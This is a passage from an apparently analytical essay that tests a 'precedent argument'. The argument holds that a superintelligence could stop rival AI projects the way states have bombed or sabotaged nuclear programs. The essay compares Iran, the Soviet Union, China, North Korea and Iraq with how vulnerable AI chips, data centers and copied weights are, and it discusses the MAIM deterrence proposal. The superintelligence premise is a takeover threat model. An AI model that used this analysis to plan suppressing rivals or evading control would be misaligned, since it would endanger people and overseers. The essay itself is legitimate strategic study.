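| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of "many years", or reportedly two and a half |

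Some of these figures are delays, and others are the total time Iran would need to build a bomb. The American agencies' figures imply a delay of about six months. Acton and Lewis's estimate of a year to a bomb implies a delay of six to nine months, if the agencies were right about how long Iran needed before the strikes. Both delays are fairly close to the Defense Intelligence Agency's first guess.

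The Pentagon and Israeli estimates are much longer. The gap with Israel probably reflects a different view of what Iran could do with what it had left. Different definitions do not explain it, because CSIS found that Israeli analysts tend to estimate the time needed to build a crude device and American analysts the time needed for a deliverable weapon, which should make the Israeli figures shorter. Rebuilding the enrichment industry would take years, but making one bomb from the existing stock could take months if Iran can recover the uranium and everything else goes well. CSIS thinks this fast route would require a lot of luck but cannot be ruled out. The longest estimates come from governments that had ordered the strikes, though CSIS argues that Israel's deserve weight because its spies have penetrated Iran's institutions so thoroughly.

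Two months after the 2026 war began, sources told Reuters that American intelligence agencies still thought Iran needed 9 to 12 months to build a nuclear weapon. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst who had led assessments of the program, was not surprised, because American strikes had not concentrated on nuclear targets and the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

Albright's institute thinks the war achieved more. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes the institute's finding that the strikes wrecked important weapons-development facilities and killed key people. Albright also told Reuters that the deaths of scientists made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. If he is right, the American figure is too low, because it includes the time needed to build the weapon. Reuters' sources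 said that some assessments differed from the consensus, and outsiders cannot tell which view is better.

### The loss of knowledge

Inspectors have not been able to measure the stock since June 2025, so 440.9 kilograms remains the standard figure. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month. In November 2025 the agency called the check "long overdue", PBS reported. All its fieldwork in Iran stopped when the war began in February 2026. In early June inspectors returned to one site, the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. Grossi told the board on 8 June that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA 2026).

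The June memorandum seemed to offer a way back to inspections. Iran denied that it had agreed to inspections of the bombed enrichment sites, but Grossi insisted that they were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still had no access to those sites. It did not know exactly where the new plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material. It had also regularly seen vehicles near the tunnel entrance and had asked to check the uranium there as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency fears Iran is moving some of the uranium to the new plant.

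The bombing caused much of this ignorance. It buried uranium and machines under rubble, where satellite images cannot show whether a cylinder is crushed or intact. It also gave Iran an incentive to spread out and hide whatever it could save, and grounds to exclude inspectors. Iran says inspectors would pass secrets to its attackers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Watchdog unable to verify Iran’s nuclear program for over a year*. However, Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, so the agency's knowledge was already incomplete.

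If bombing leaves outsiders knowing less about a program, that loss can cancel out the benefit of the delay. Suppose that before the bombing Iran needed five months to make a bomb, and outsiders had a 20 percent chance of noticing each month. Iran would have had a 33 percent chance of finishing undetected. If the bombing doubled the time to ten months but halved the monthly chance of detection to 10 percent, that chance would rise to 35 percent. The real detection rates are secret, and Israel and the United States have plenty of sources besides the IAEA. They found and killed Khamenei, and they watch the Isfahan site continuously. But they would need to notice activity at sites they may not know about, and The Jerusalem Post reports signs that Iran may abandon the old sites and build new ones.

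### What the campaigns cost

The strikes on Iraq in 1981 killed about 11 people. Iran's government counted more than a thousand dead in 12 days of fighting in June 2025, and Iranian missiles killed 31 people in Israel, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*.

The war of 2026 was far deadlier. By 7 April HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had documented 3,636 deaths in Iran. It identified 1,701 of the dead as civilians, including at least 254 children. Iran's health ministry gives a similar total, while Hengaw, a Norway-based group, estimates 7,650 deaths, most of them in the armed forces. The worst single strike on civilians was an American missile attack on a primary school in Minab on the first day, which killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils. Official counts list 73 deaths in Israel and 23 among Americans.

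Many people died in countries that neither started the war nor were its main target. Lebanon's health ministry counts more than 4,300 deaths in Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah, an ally of Iran. The World Health Organization counts more than 2,300 in Yemen, where the civil war escalated. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at airports, ports and data centers around the Gulf, and nearly 80 people have died in the six Arab Gulf monarchies. Iranian drones heavily damaged a passenger terminal at Kuwait's main airport. On 17 May a drone hit electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed its emergency diesel generators. According to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*, Iran says an attack on its territory hit a structure 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor.

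Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply used to pass. The naval commander quoted by Xinhua said that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95 percent. The closure caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record and raised prices around the world. By November the Pentagon had spent an estimated $48.3 billion on the war. Trump's party lost control of Congress that month, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the loss on the war.

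The nuclear program was not the only reason for the war, so it would be wrong to attribute every death to the effort to delay an Iranian bomb. But Vance had called preventing such a bomb "the goal of this operation", and Iran's retaliation was a foreseeable result of attacking it. Nobody tried to kill Iran's population, and even on Hengaw's estimate, fewer than one Iranian in 10,000 died. In that sense the war still fits the words "without mass killing" in premise 1, though much less well than the raid on Osirak. The 2026 war killed several times as many people as the strikes of June 2025, but the extra force seems to have added little delay, and on the American estimate it added none.

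### Crippled, or more determined

Albright makes a good case that the program is crippled. In June 2026 he called the military campaign "very successful" from a technical point of view and said that "the centrifuge program as it was no longer exists", according to Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has argued that Iran is also less able to protect a rush to a bomb because the strikes destroyed much of its air defense. Iran's leaders know that Israel and the United States are willing to attack and can find people as well as buildings.

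Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations says that "the capability is largely still there". Iran may also want a bomb more than before. It declared a new plant and was attacked the next day, and in 2026 it was attacked after another round of negotiations. Its leaders could reasonably conclude that neither inspections nor talks will protect them. Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead, and his son Mojtaba has succeeded him. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and there is no public evidence that the new leader has ordered one, so the claim that Iran wants one more than before is an inference from what its leaders should have learned from these events.

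Geranmayeh and Albright disagree less than these quotations suggest. Albright describes an industry that has lost nearly all its machines, and he agrees that what remains is dangerous. It is harder to know whether Iran's leaders will use what remains. Almost 18 months after the June 2025 strikes, Iran is not known to have built a bomb, although American intelligence thought it could do so in a year or less. That estimate measures how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so the lack of a known bomb does not refute it. Iran's leaders may have been deterred, may not have decided, or may have decided but been unable to reach the uranium without being seen.

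This pause does not prove that the bombing worked, since Iraq also seemed to have given up by three and a half years after the Osirak raid. Less than half that time has passed since June 2025, and Iran has been at war or under blockade for much of it. Iran also starts with far more expertise than Iraq did, and with uranium that Iraq never had.

The two campaigns delayed the program, probably by months if Iran can recover the uranium and by years if it cannot. To prevent a bomb permanently, the United States and Israel would at least have to get the uranium removed or diluted. American officials have considered sending troops into Isfahan to seize it, which Reuters describes as dangerous. The alternative is for Iran to surrender or dilute it under inspection, as the June memorandum envisaged. Another bombing campaign looks unlikely to achieve either. The Arms Control Association also doubts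 that Trump will escalate the conflict, because both parties in Congress would probably object.

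## Why states have stopped short of mass killing

Even in the war of 2026, the United States and Israel did not try to kill Iran's population. Premise 4 of the precedent argument is that a superintelligence would choose less lethal means where they are enough. Whether such restraint by states supports this premise depends on the reasons for the restraint.

### Four reasons to spare a population

A government may see no need for mass killing. A weapons program employs thousands of people in a few dozen buildings, so destroying the buildings may be enough. The government may also decide to tolerate a rival's bomb. In other cases, it may fear retaliation against its own cities or an ally's, or expect mass killing to fail or take more resources than it has. Its officials may also think mass killing wrong or unlawful, or expect voters and allies to think so.

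In a raid like the one on Osirak, all four reasons favor restraint, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. We can learn more from cases in which officials considered far more violence and recorded why they decided against it. Even then, the reasons they recorded may not be the real ones. An official who is horrified by a plan may call it impractical because that argument is more likely to persuade generals.

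States have not always shown restraint. In 149 BC Rome attacked Carthage, an old rival that had just surrendered its weapons, largely because Roman senators feared it would recover. Three years later Roman soldiers took the city, killed much of its population and enslaved about 50,000 survivors. Carthage could not retaliate against Rome itself, and Rome could sustain the siege.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

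The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but leaders often advocated it cryptically because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. The title of Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) describes the worry behind the idea, that the American lead would lose value with every bomb the Soviets built, which was an argument for using it soon.

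A preventive atomic war would have been mass killing. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and injure 4 million more. It also concluded that the bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could still advance into Western Europe. So even before the Soviets had a bomb, they could have retaliated against America's allies.

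The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. The chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that in early 1950 President Truman backed work on a hydrogen bomb and ordered a review of American aims in light of the Soviet test. The review, also called NSC-68, rejected preventive war. According to the review, an atomic attack would not force the Soviet government to surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

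Truman's government enforced this view in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

The idea of preventive war came back under President Eisenhower. In September 1953 he wrote that the United States might one day have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The next year a military study group suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real menace. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this violated the principles on which the nation was founded. Eisenhower asked a meeting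 of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. His administration formally rejected preventive war around the end of 1954, by which time the Soviets might have been able to destroy some American cities.

The Truman administration seems to have held back from attacking the Soviet nuclear program mainly because it expected an attack to fail. Fear of retaliation grew under Eisenhower. There were also moral objections, but they were more about striking first than about how many people would die. American bombers had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and American plans still called for atomic attacks on Soviet cities if the Soviets started a war. Nobody attacked the Soviet program, and by the mid-1980s it had produced about 40,000 warheads.

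### China in 1963 and 1964

China could not hit the American mainland in the early 1960s, so it is a better test of the other reasons for restraint. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what American officials planned. In January 1963, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told the director of the CIA that President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Another official remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous airplane could destroy the few Chinese nuclear facilities.

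That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, listed ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. The list included diplomacy, sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected Chinese target. Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, signed the covering memo. He called open force unrealistic because China might retaliate, the fighting might escalate, and the United States would struggle to justify the attack abroad. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. In July Kennedy had his envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said having the bomb would make China more restrained.

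Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear site at Baotou without China shooting them down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles he had approved in 1961.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most thorough analysis. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. In April 1964 he assessed several ways of attacking the program. An air attack would take many sorties, and American intelligence might not have found all the targets. A successful attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. China might strike Taiwan or American bases,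 and critics abroad might call the attack racist. He also saw a large benefit, since India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb. The advisers ruled out an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but left open a strike if war broke out for other reasons. An election was weeks away, and Johnson was running as the candidate of peace. Ten days later the United States approached the Soviet ambassador a last time about joint action, but he showed no interest. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

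American analysts had expected China to build a plutonium bomb and thought Baotou had the reactor for it. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had believed to be unfinished. A successful raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant standing.

Officials held back because an attack on China's nuclear program looked dangerous, likely to achieve only a delay, and not really necessary. In these documents, morality appears mostly as concern about world opinion, which officials treated as one more drawback. George Rathjens, an arms control official, disagreed about the necessity, pointing out that the United States would suffer far more from losing two or three of its largest cities than China would from losing two or three of its own. But Burr and Richelson conclude that forecasts that a nuclear China would be cautious proved much more accurate than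 Kennedy's fears.

### North Korea in 1994

Fear of retaliation mattered most in the crisis over North Korea, although North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. Sigal writes in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* that the United States nearly went to war in June 1994. North Korea had shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and begun removing fuel that contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The Clinton administration considered destroying part of the complex with cruise missiles.

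The casualty estimates that worried officials were for the war that might follow. The Pentagon expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers to be dead or wounded within three months, according to a report on infonews.ca. In Sokolski's 2016 essay collection *Should We Let the Bomb Spread?*, the political scientist John Mueller cites another Pentagon estimate that a full-scale war could kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans, and cause about a trillion dollars in economic destruction. The two estimates are compatible, because the larger one includes civilians and covers the whole war.

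South Korea would have suffered most in another Korean war. In April 1994 its defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told the US defense secretary, William Perry, that such a war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable that the National Security Archive (2014) published. Perry replied that the United States would not start one. American commanders expected to win, and General Gary Luck assured President Clinton that his forces could reach North Korea's border with China in six months, according to PBS's *20 years later commemorating war averted*. But Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and no plan could protect it completely.

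Even the milder measures were dangerous. Washington was preparing sanctions and sending reinforcements, and some of those involved later thought that North Korea might have responded by attacking first. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June opened the way to an agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium production, but the country tested a bomb 12 years later.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not generally deter attacks on nuclear programs. North Korea was an unusual target because it could do so much damage with conventional weapons.

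### Iraq in 2003

In 2003, Iraq had little ability to retaliate. It had lost most of its military strength in 1991, and American leaders expected a quick victory. Kenneth Pollack, whose 2002 book made an influential case for invading, thought the war might cause thousands of deaths and cost tens of billions of dollars. The UN Security Council did not authorize the invasion, and France, Germany and Russia opposed it. About seven in ten Americans supported the war when it began.

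The United States set out to remove Iraq's government and did so within weeks. The state then collapsed, and an insurgency and a sectarian civil war followed. Iraq Body Count, a British-based project, attributed 37 percent of civilian deaths in the first two years to American-led forces. Insurgents, criminals and unidentified attackers killed most of the others.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely because researchers used different methods. Iraq Body Count adds up violent deaths from news reports and from hospital, morgue and other official records, so it misses unreported deaths. Surveys avoid this problem because researchers ask a sample of households who has died and scale up the answers. The Iraq Family Health Survey, run by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, covered 9,345 households. Gilbert Burnham and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University covered 1,849. Burnham's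 team recorded about 300 violent deaths after the invasion, so each represented some 2,000 nationwide, and a few unusual neighborhoods could have changed the result greatly. Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in 2011, when people had to remember deaths from up to ten years earlier. Burnham's and Hagopian's teams both estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause beyond what the prewar death rate would have produced.

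| Study | Period from March 2003 | What it measures | Deaths (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | To December 2011 | Reported violent deaths, including combatants | About 162,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | To June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 (104,000 to 223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | To July 2006 | Excess deaths | 655,000 (393,000 to 943,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | To June 2011 | Excess deaths | 405,000 (48,000 to 751,000) |

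Burnham's figure is probably too high. About 600,000 of the excess deaths he estimated were violent, four times the number that the much larger health survey found for almost the same period. The American Association for Public Opinion Research also censured him for refusing to disclose details of his methods. A death toll of between 150,000 and 500,000 by 2011 fits the other evidence. Even 150,000 is more than ten thousand times the number who died in the raid on Osirak.

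### Mueller's argument and the reply

Mueller thinks that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have done more harm than the spread itself. He argues that countries that acquired the bomb have used it only for prestige and deterrence, even under Stalin and Mao, whom he considers deranged. The war in Iraq killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. He also cites the sanctions on Iraq before 2003 and the near-war of 1994, when Washington risked a million deaths over weapons that he thought could kill a few tens of thousands. He concludes that avoiding wars based on worst-case fantasies should take priority over preventing proliferation.

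The sanctions claim is the weakest of these. Mueller relies on disputed studies that attributed hundreds of thousands of deaths, mostly of young children, to sanctions. He acknowledges in a note that Saddam's government may have manipulated the numbers, and household surveys after 2003 found no such rise in child deaths. His estimate for North Korea is also out of date, because the country now has dozens of warheads and has tested a far more powerful bomb. The invasion of Iraq therefore accounts for nearly all the deaths in his argument.

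Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, replies in the same book that the invasion was not really about proliferation. He and Mueller both cite an interview in which Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defense secretary, discussed why the administration had emphasized Iraq's supposed weapons. Gilinsky takes it to mean that the weapons were a convenient justification, while Mueller takes it as evidence that they were the core of the public case for war. Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, said in 2008 that if the administration had not believed Iraq had the weapons, it would probably have looked for other ways to constrain Saddam. So fear of the weapons helped make the war politically possible, whatever the leaders' motives, and Mueller can reasonably count at least some of the deaths.

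Gilinsky's other reply is that the world has been lucky. When an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, five of the six safeguards against an explosion failed on a hydrogen bomb that fell from it. More nuclear states would also mean more pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war. Today's nine make 36 pairs, and 20 would make 190.

Prevention should therefore be judged by how many deaths it avoids, not by comparison with Hiroshima. Suppose a preventive war kills 200,000 people, and the nuclear war it might avert would kill five million. The preventive war saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of the nuclear war by more than four percentage points. In Iraq the reduction was probably close to zero, because there was no longer a program to stop. A Korean war that killed a million people would have had to lower the chance by more than 20 points. Mueller's argument is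 strong against wars of this size, but it has little force against sabotage or inspection, which kill few people or none.

### What the reasons depend on

The United States never attacked the Soviet, Chinese or North Korean nuclear programs, and all three countries got the bomb. American officials had found no gentler method that would permanently stop any of these programs. They accepted an armed rival because they thought they could deter it and because attacking looked worse. Such restraint depends on being able to coexist with a rival.

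The fact that a gentler method would suffice explains little by itself about why states have stopped short of mass killing. It restrains only those who object to the killing or would face consequences for it. Governments nearly always have at least one of these reasons for restraint, so the record rarely shows what they would do with neither.

States fear retaliation because they have cities, bases and allies that they cannot move out of range. That fear also depends on whether the target can hit back after an attack, which is why it protected North Korea better than Iraq. Some obstacles to mass killing are physical and would limit any attacker, such as the number of bombs and aircraft required. Others are political. Lyndon Johnson had an election to win, and American leaders needed the cooperation of allies who would have been exposed to retaliation. Voters do not always restrain a government,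 though, as American support for the invasion of Iraq showed.

Law alone looks weak, since it did not stop Israel in 1981 or the United States in 2003. Moral concern seems to have restrained states more, both through officials such as Ridgway and through leaders' expectations of what the public would accept. Such concern depends on the people in a government and the people they answer to. But in every case here, states also had other reasons for restraint. Even during the American atomic monopoly, when the Soviets could not have dropped an atomic bomb on an American city, planners expected an atomic attack to fail. These cases therefore cannot show whether moral concern alone would have held a government back, let alone whether an AI would share that concern.

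## AI development as a target compared with nuclear programs

Premise 2 of the precedent argument is that the conditions that allowed states to stop nuclear programs also hold for AI development. Israel could stop Syria's program by bombing it in 2007 because the program depended on one large building that Syria could not replace, and Syria had no finished plutonium to hide. Bombing achieved less against Iran, which had thousands of centrifuges, the people to build more, and a stock of uranium that survived. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether an AI project is more like Syria's program or Iran's.

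To train a leading AI model, a company uses tens of thousands of specialized chips to adjust the model's weights, usually for weeks or months, until its output scores well. The chips sit in a data center, a building full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. Training produces a file of weights, and the company needs chips again whenever it runs the model.

### Chips and the factories that make them

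Very few companies can produce the chips used for advanced AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, so chip production is a narrower choke point than enrichment. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

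Closing the factories would not affect the chips that customers already have. Suppose the world's data centers hold 10 million suitable chips, and a tenth of those still working fail each year. With no new supply, about 5.9 million would still work after five years and 1.2 million after twenty. This decline is slow, but it would help anyone trying to stop AI development. Opponents of a nuclear program have no such advantage, because uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms, so a hidden stock would not decay noticeably within any relevant period.

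*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments guard advanced chips as they guard enriched uranium. Both are scarce, but a chip works more like a centrifuge, because it is used to make the dangerous product and can be reused for the next model.

Inspectors can also infer less about an owner's plans from chips than from uranium. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so even a particle of it is important evidence. The same chip can train a weather model or a superintelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that checking on the military ones would require access to a country's economic and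 military secrets. Nuclear technology has narrower uses, and outsiders can recognize its plants.

### What outsiders can see

The largest AI data centers are easier to find than an enrichment plant. They need about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, while the centrifuges needed to make material for one bomb a year can run on roughly a megawatt. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily.

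Satellite images of a data center don't show what its computers are doing, so a site that trains models may look much like one that runs them for customers. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, put the number of data centers worldwide at more than ten thousand, and most have nothing to do with training leading models.

Smuggling gives some evidence of how well governments can track the chips themselves. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have got around the rules by buying through other countries. The policy analysts Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, while nuclear inspectors worry when a plant's measurements are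 uncertain by 1 percent.

Even the manufacturer may not know where its chips end up. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told a US Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Huang had a commercial reason to play down smuggling, because stricter enforcement could reduce Nvidia's sales, so his testimony about it is stronger evidence than his earlier denial.

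Buyers who smuggle chips might still be unable to hide a large training project. They have to bring the chips together and supply them with power, and a building full of smuggled chips is as visible as one full of legally bought chips. Evading customs officers also does not show that a project could evade intelligence agencies like those that watched Iran, which have more resources. But without knowing how many chips a country has, nobody can tell whether its known data centers hold all of them.

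Hendrycks and Khoja mention technology to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers as possible remedies. These would resemble the IAEA's seals and cameras, and would work best for chips sold after the system began. Inspectors would have no reliable starting count for chips already in circulation, just as they had none for the centrifuges Iran made after it removed the cameras from its workshops.

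### Know-how and copies

The tacit knowledge needed to train a leading model is harder to eliminate than a weapons program's. Thousands of people at competing companies in several countries have it and move between employers, and researchers have published many of the basic methods. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most leading AI companies plan to hand AI research over to AI systems. If they succeed, much of the skill will be stored in the models' weights. Unlike weapons skills, which MacKenzie and Spinardi argued eventually die out if nobody practices them, it will last as long as someone keeps the file and has chips to run it.

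The largest difference between AI and nuclear programs is that a model's weights are easy to copy. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Dividing 400 kilograms of enriched uranium between two hiding places leaves 200 kilograms in each, whereas copying a model to two places puts the complete model in both. If searchers have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of 20 copies, there is a 64 percent chance that they miss at least one.

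A copy of an AI model needs chips to run, just as Syria's fuel rods needed a reactor. Syria had no second reactor, but many commercial data centers around the world have chips that can run AI models.

AI models can also be stolen, because they can be copied. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks replied in a comment that theft is arguably a way to disable a rival's project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That makes sense for a government that wants to avoid falling behind, but not for anyone who wants to have no rivals at all, because each theft adds another rival.

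### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centers

There has been one physical test so far of how data centers withstand attack. Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone strike nearby. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, this may have been the first time anyone targeted data centers in a war.

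AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that around 60 AWS services failed in the first outage. Customers of banks, payment companies, ride-sharing apps and food delivery services noticed the disruption.

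Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which the usual backup plans did not allow for. Customers were responsible for keeping more distant copies, and those who had them could restart their services in another region. AWS advised customers to move.

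The buildings took much longer to recover. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that on 30 April AWS said both regions still could not support customers' applications, and that full recovery could take nearly half a year. This may be partly because Iran kept attacking. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that drones and missiles hit the sites several times during the war.

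Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers confirm that such facilities are soft targets. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that a data center has an address, "and that address can be hit by a drone". The strikes also show that repair time can be a poor measure of how long the work is delayed, because a data center's work, unlike that of the Osirak reactor, can sometimes restart from a backup copy in another country.

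A training project should recover more easily than these cloud sites in one respect, because developers regularly save the partly trained weights. If they keep a copy elsewhere, they lose only the work done since the last save. But replacing the lost computing capacity should be harder, because training needs a very large number of scarce chips in one place or closely linked, and spare capacity on that scale is rare. A bank's payment system, by contrast, can move to almost any region with ordinary servers. Vogt and Kollars expect the "megacampuses" that companies are building for AI to become high-value targets in future wars.

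### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for applying this kind of pressure to AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rival governments would therefore sabotage any project that came close to building one. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return.

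MAIM includes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that such a ladder gives a rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

The arrangement would be stable only if governments told one another which projects they consider intolerable, left their own AI projects exposed to sabotage instead of hardening them, and accepted some inspection. Hendrycks and his coauthors give as their main example of an intolerable project an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs do AI research without human involvement. They also want large data centers built far from cities, which would reduce the number of people an attack might kill. *AI Governance to Avoid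 Extinction* (2025) adds that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to see what a project is doing and disrupt it.

If MAIM could work, AI development would be vulnerable in roughly the way premise 2 requires. But in their September 2025 reply to critics, its defenders Hendrycks and Khoja say only that MAIM should hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until governments can agree on something more stable and easier to verify. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They wrote this three months after the June 2025 strikes, which had delayed the program without removing the uranium, and five months before the United States went to war with Iran again.

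### Red lines and recovery

MIRI's critique draws on deterrence research to list seven conditions for a threat to work. Three of them concern the red line, the point at which the threatened party has gone too far. Rivals must be unable to get what they want without crossing it, and it must be clear and possible to monitor. MIRI thinks an intelligence recursion would meet none of these three conditions well as a red line. It would come so late that a government might have little time to react. The automation of AI research also increases gradually, so no single step would obviously justify an attack. Even developers, who know more than a foreign government would, cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model considerably more capable after its initial training.

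MIRI also finds a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues say governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections, governments might not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used one to take down the US power grid. This example shows that uncertainty about the response can deter an attacker, but it does not address MIRI's main concern, which is uncertainty about whether the prohibited act has happened. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could automate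 the last part of its research without any visible change to the building.

The critics can exaggerate how clear the lines were for nuclear programs. Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but premise 2 is about programs that have not yet produced a weapon. Israel and its critics still disagree about whether Osirak was part of a weapons program, and the United States missed most of Iraq's enrichment work in the 1980s. Physics does at least fix the nuclear threshold, since enriching 25 kilograms of uranium to weapons grade takes as much separation work today as it did in 1945. AI has no comparable fixed quantity, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that chips and algorithms will probably keep improving. It concludes that a deterrence arrangement is likely to be temporary.

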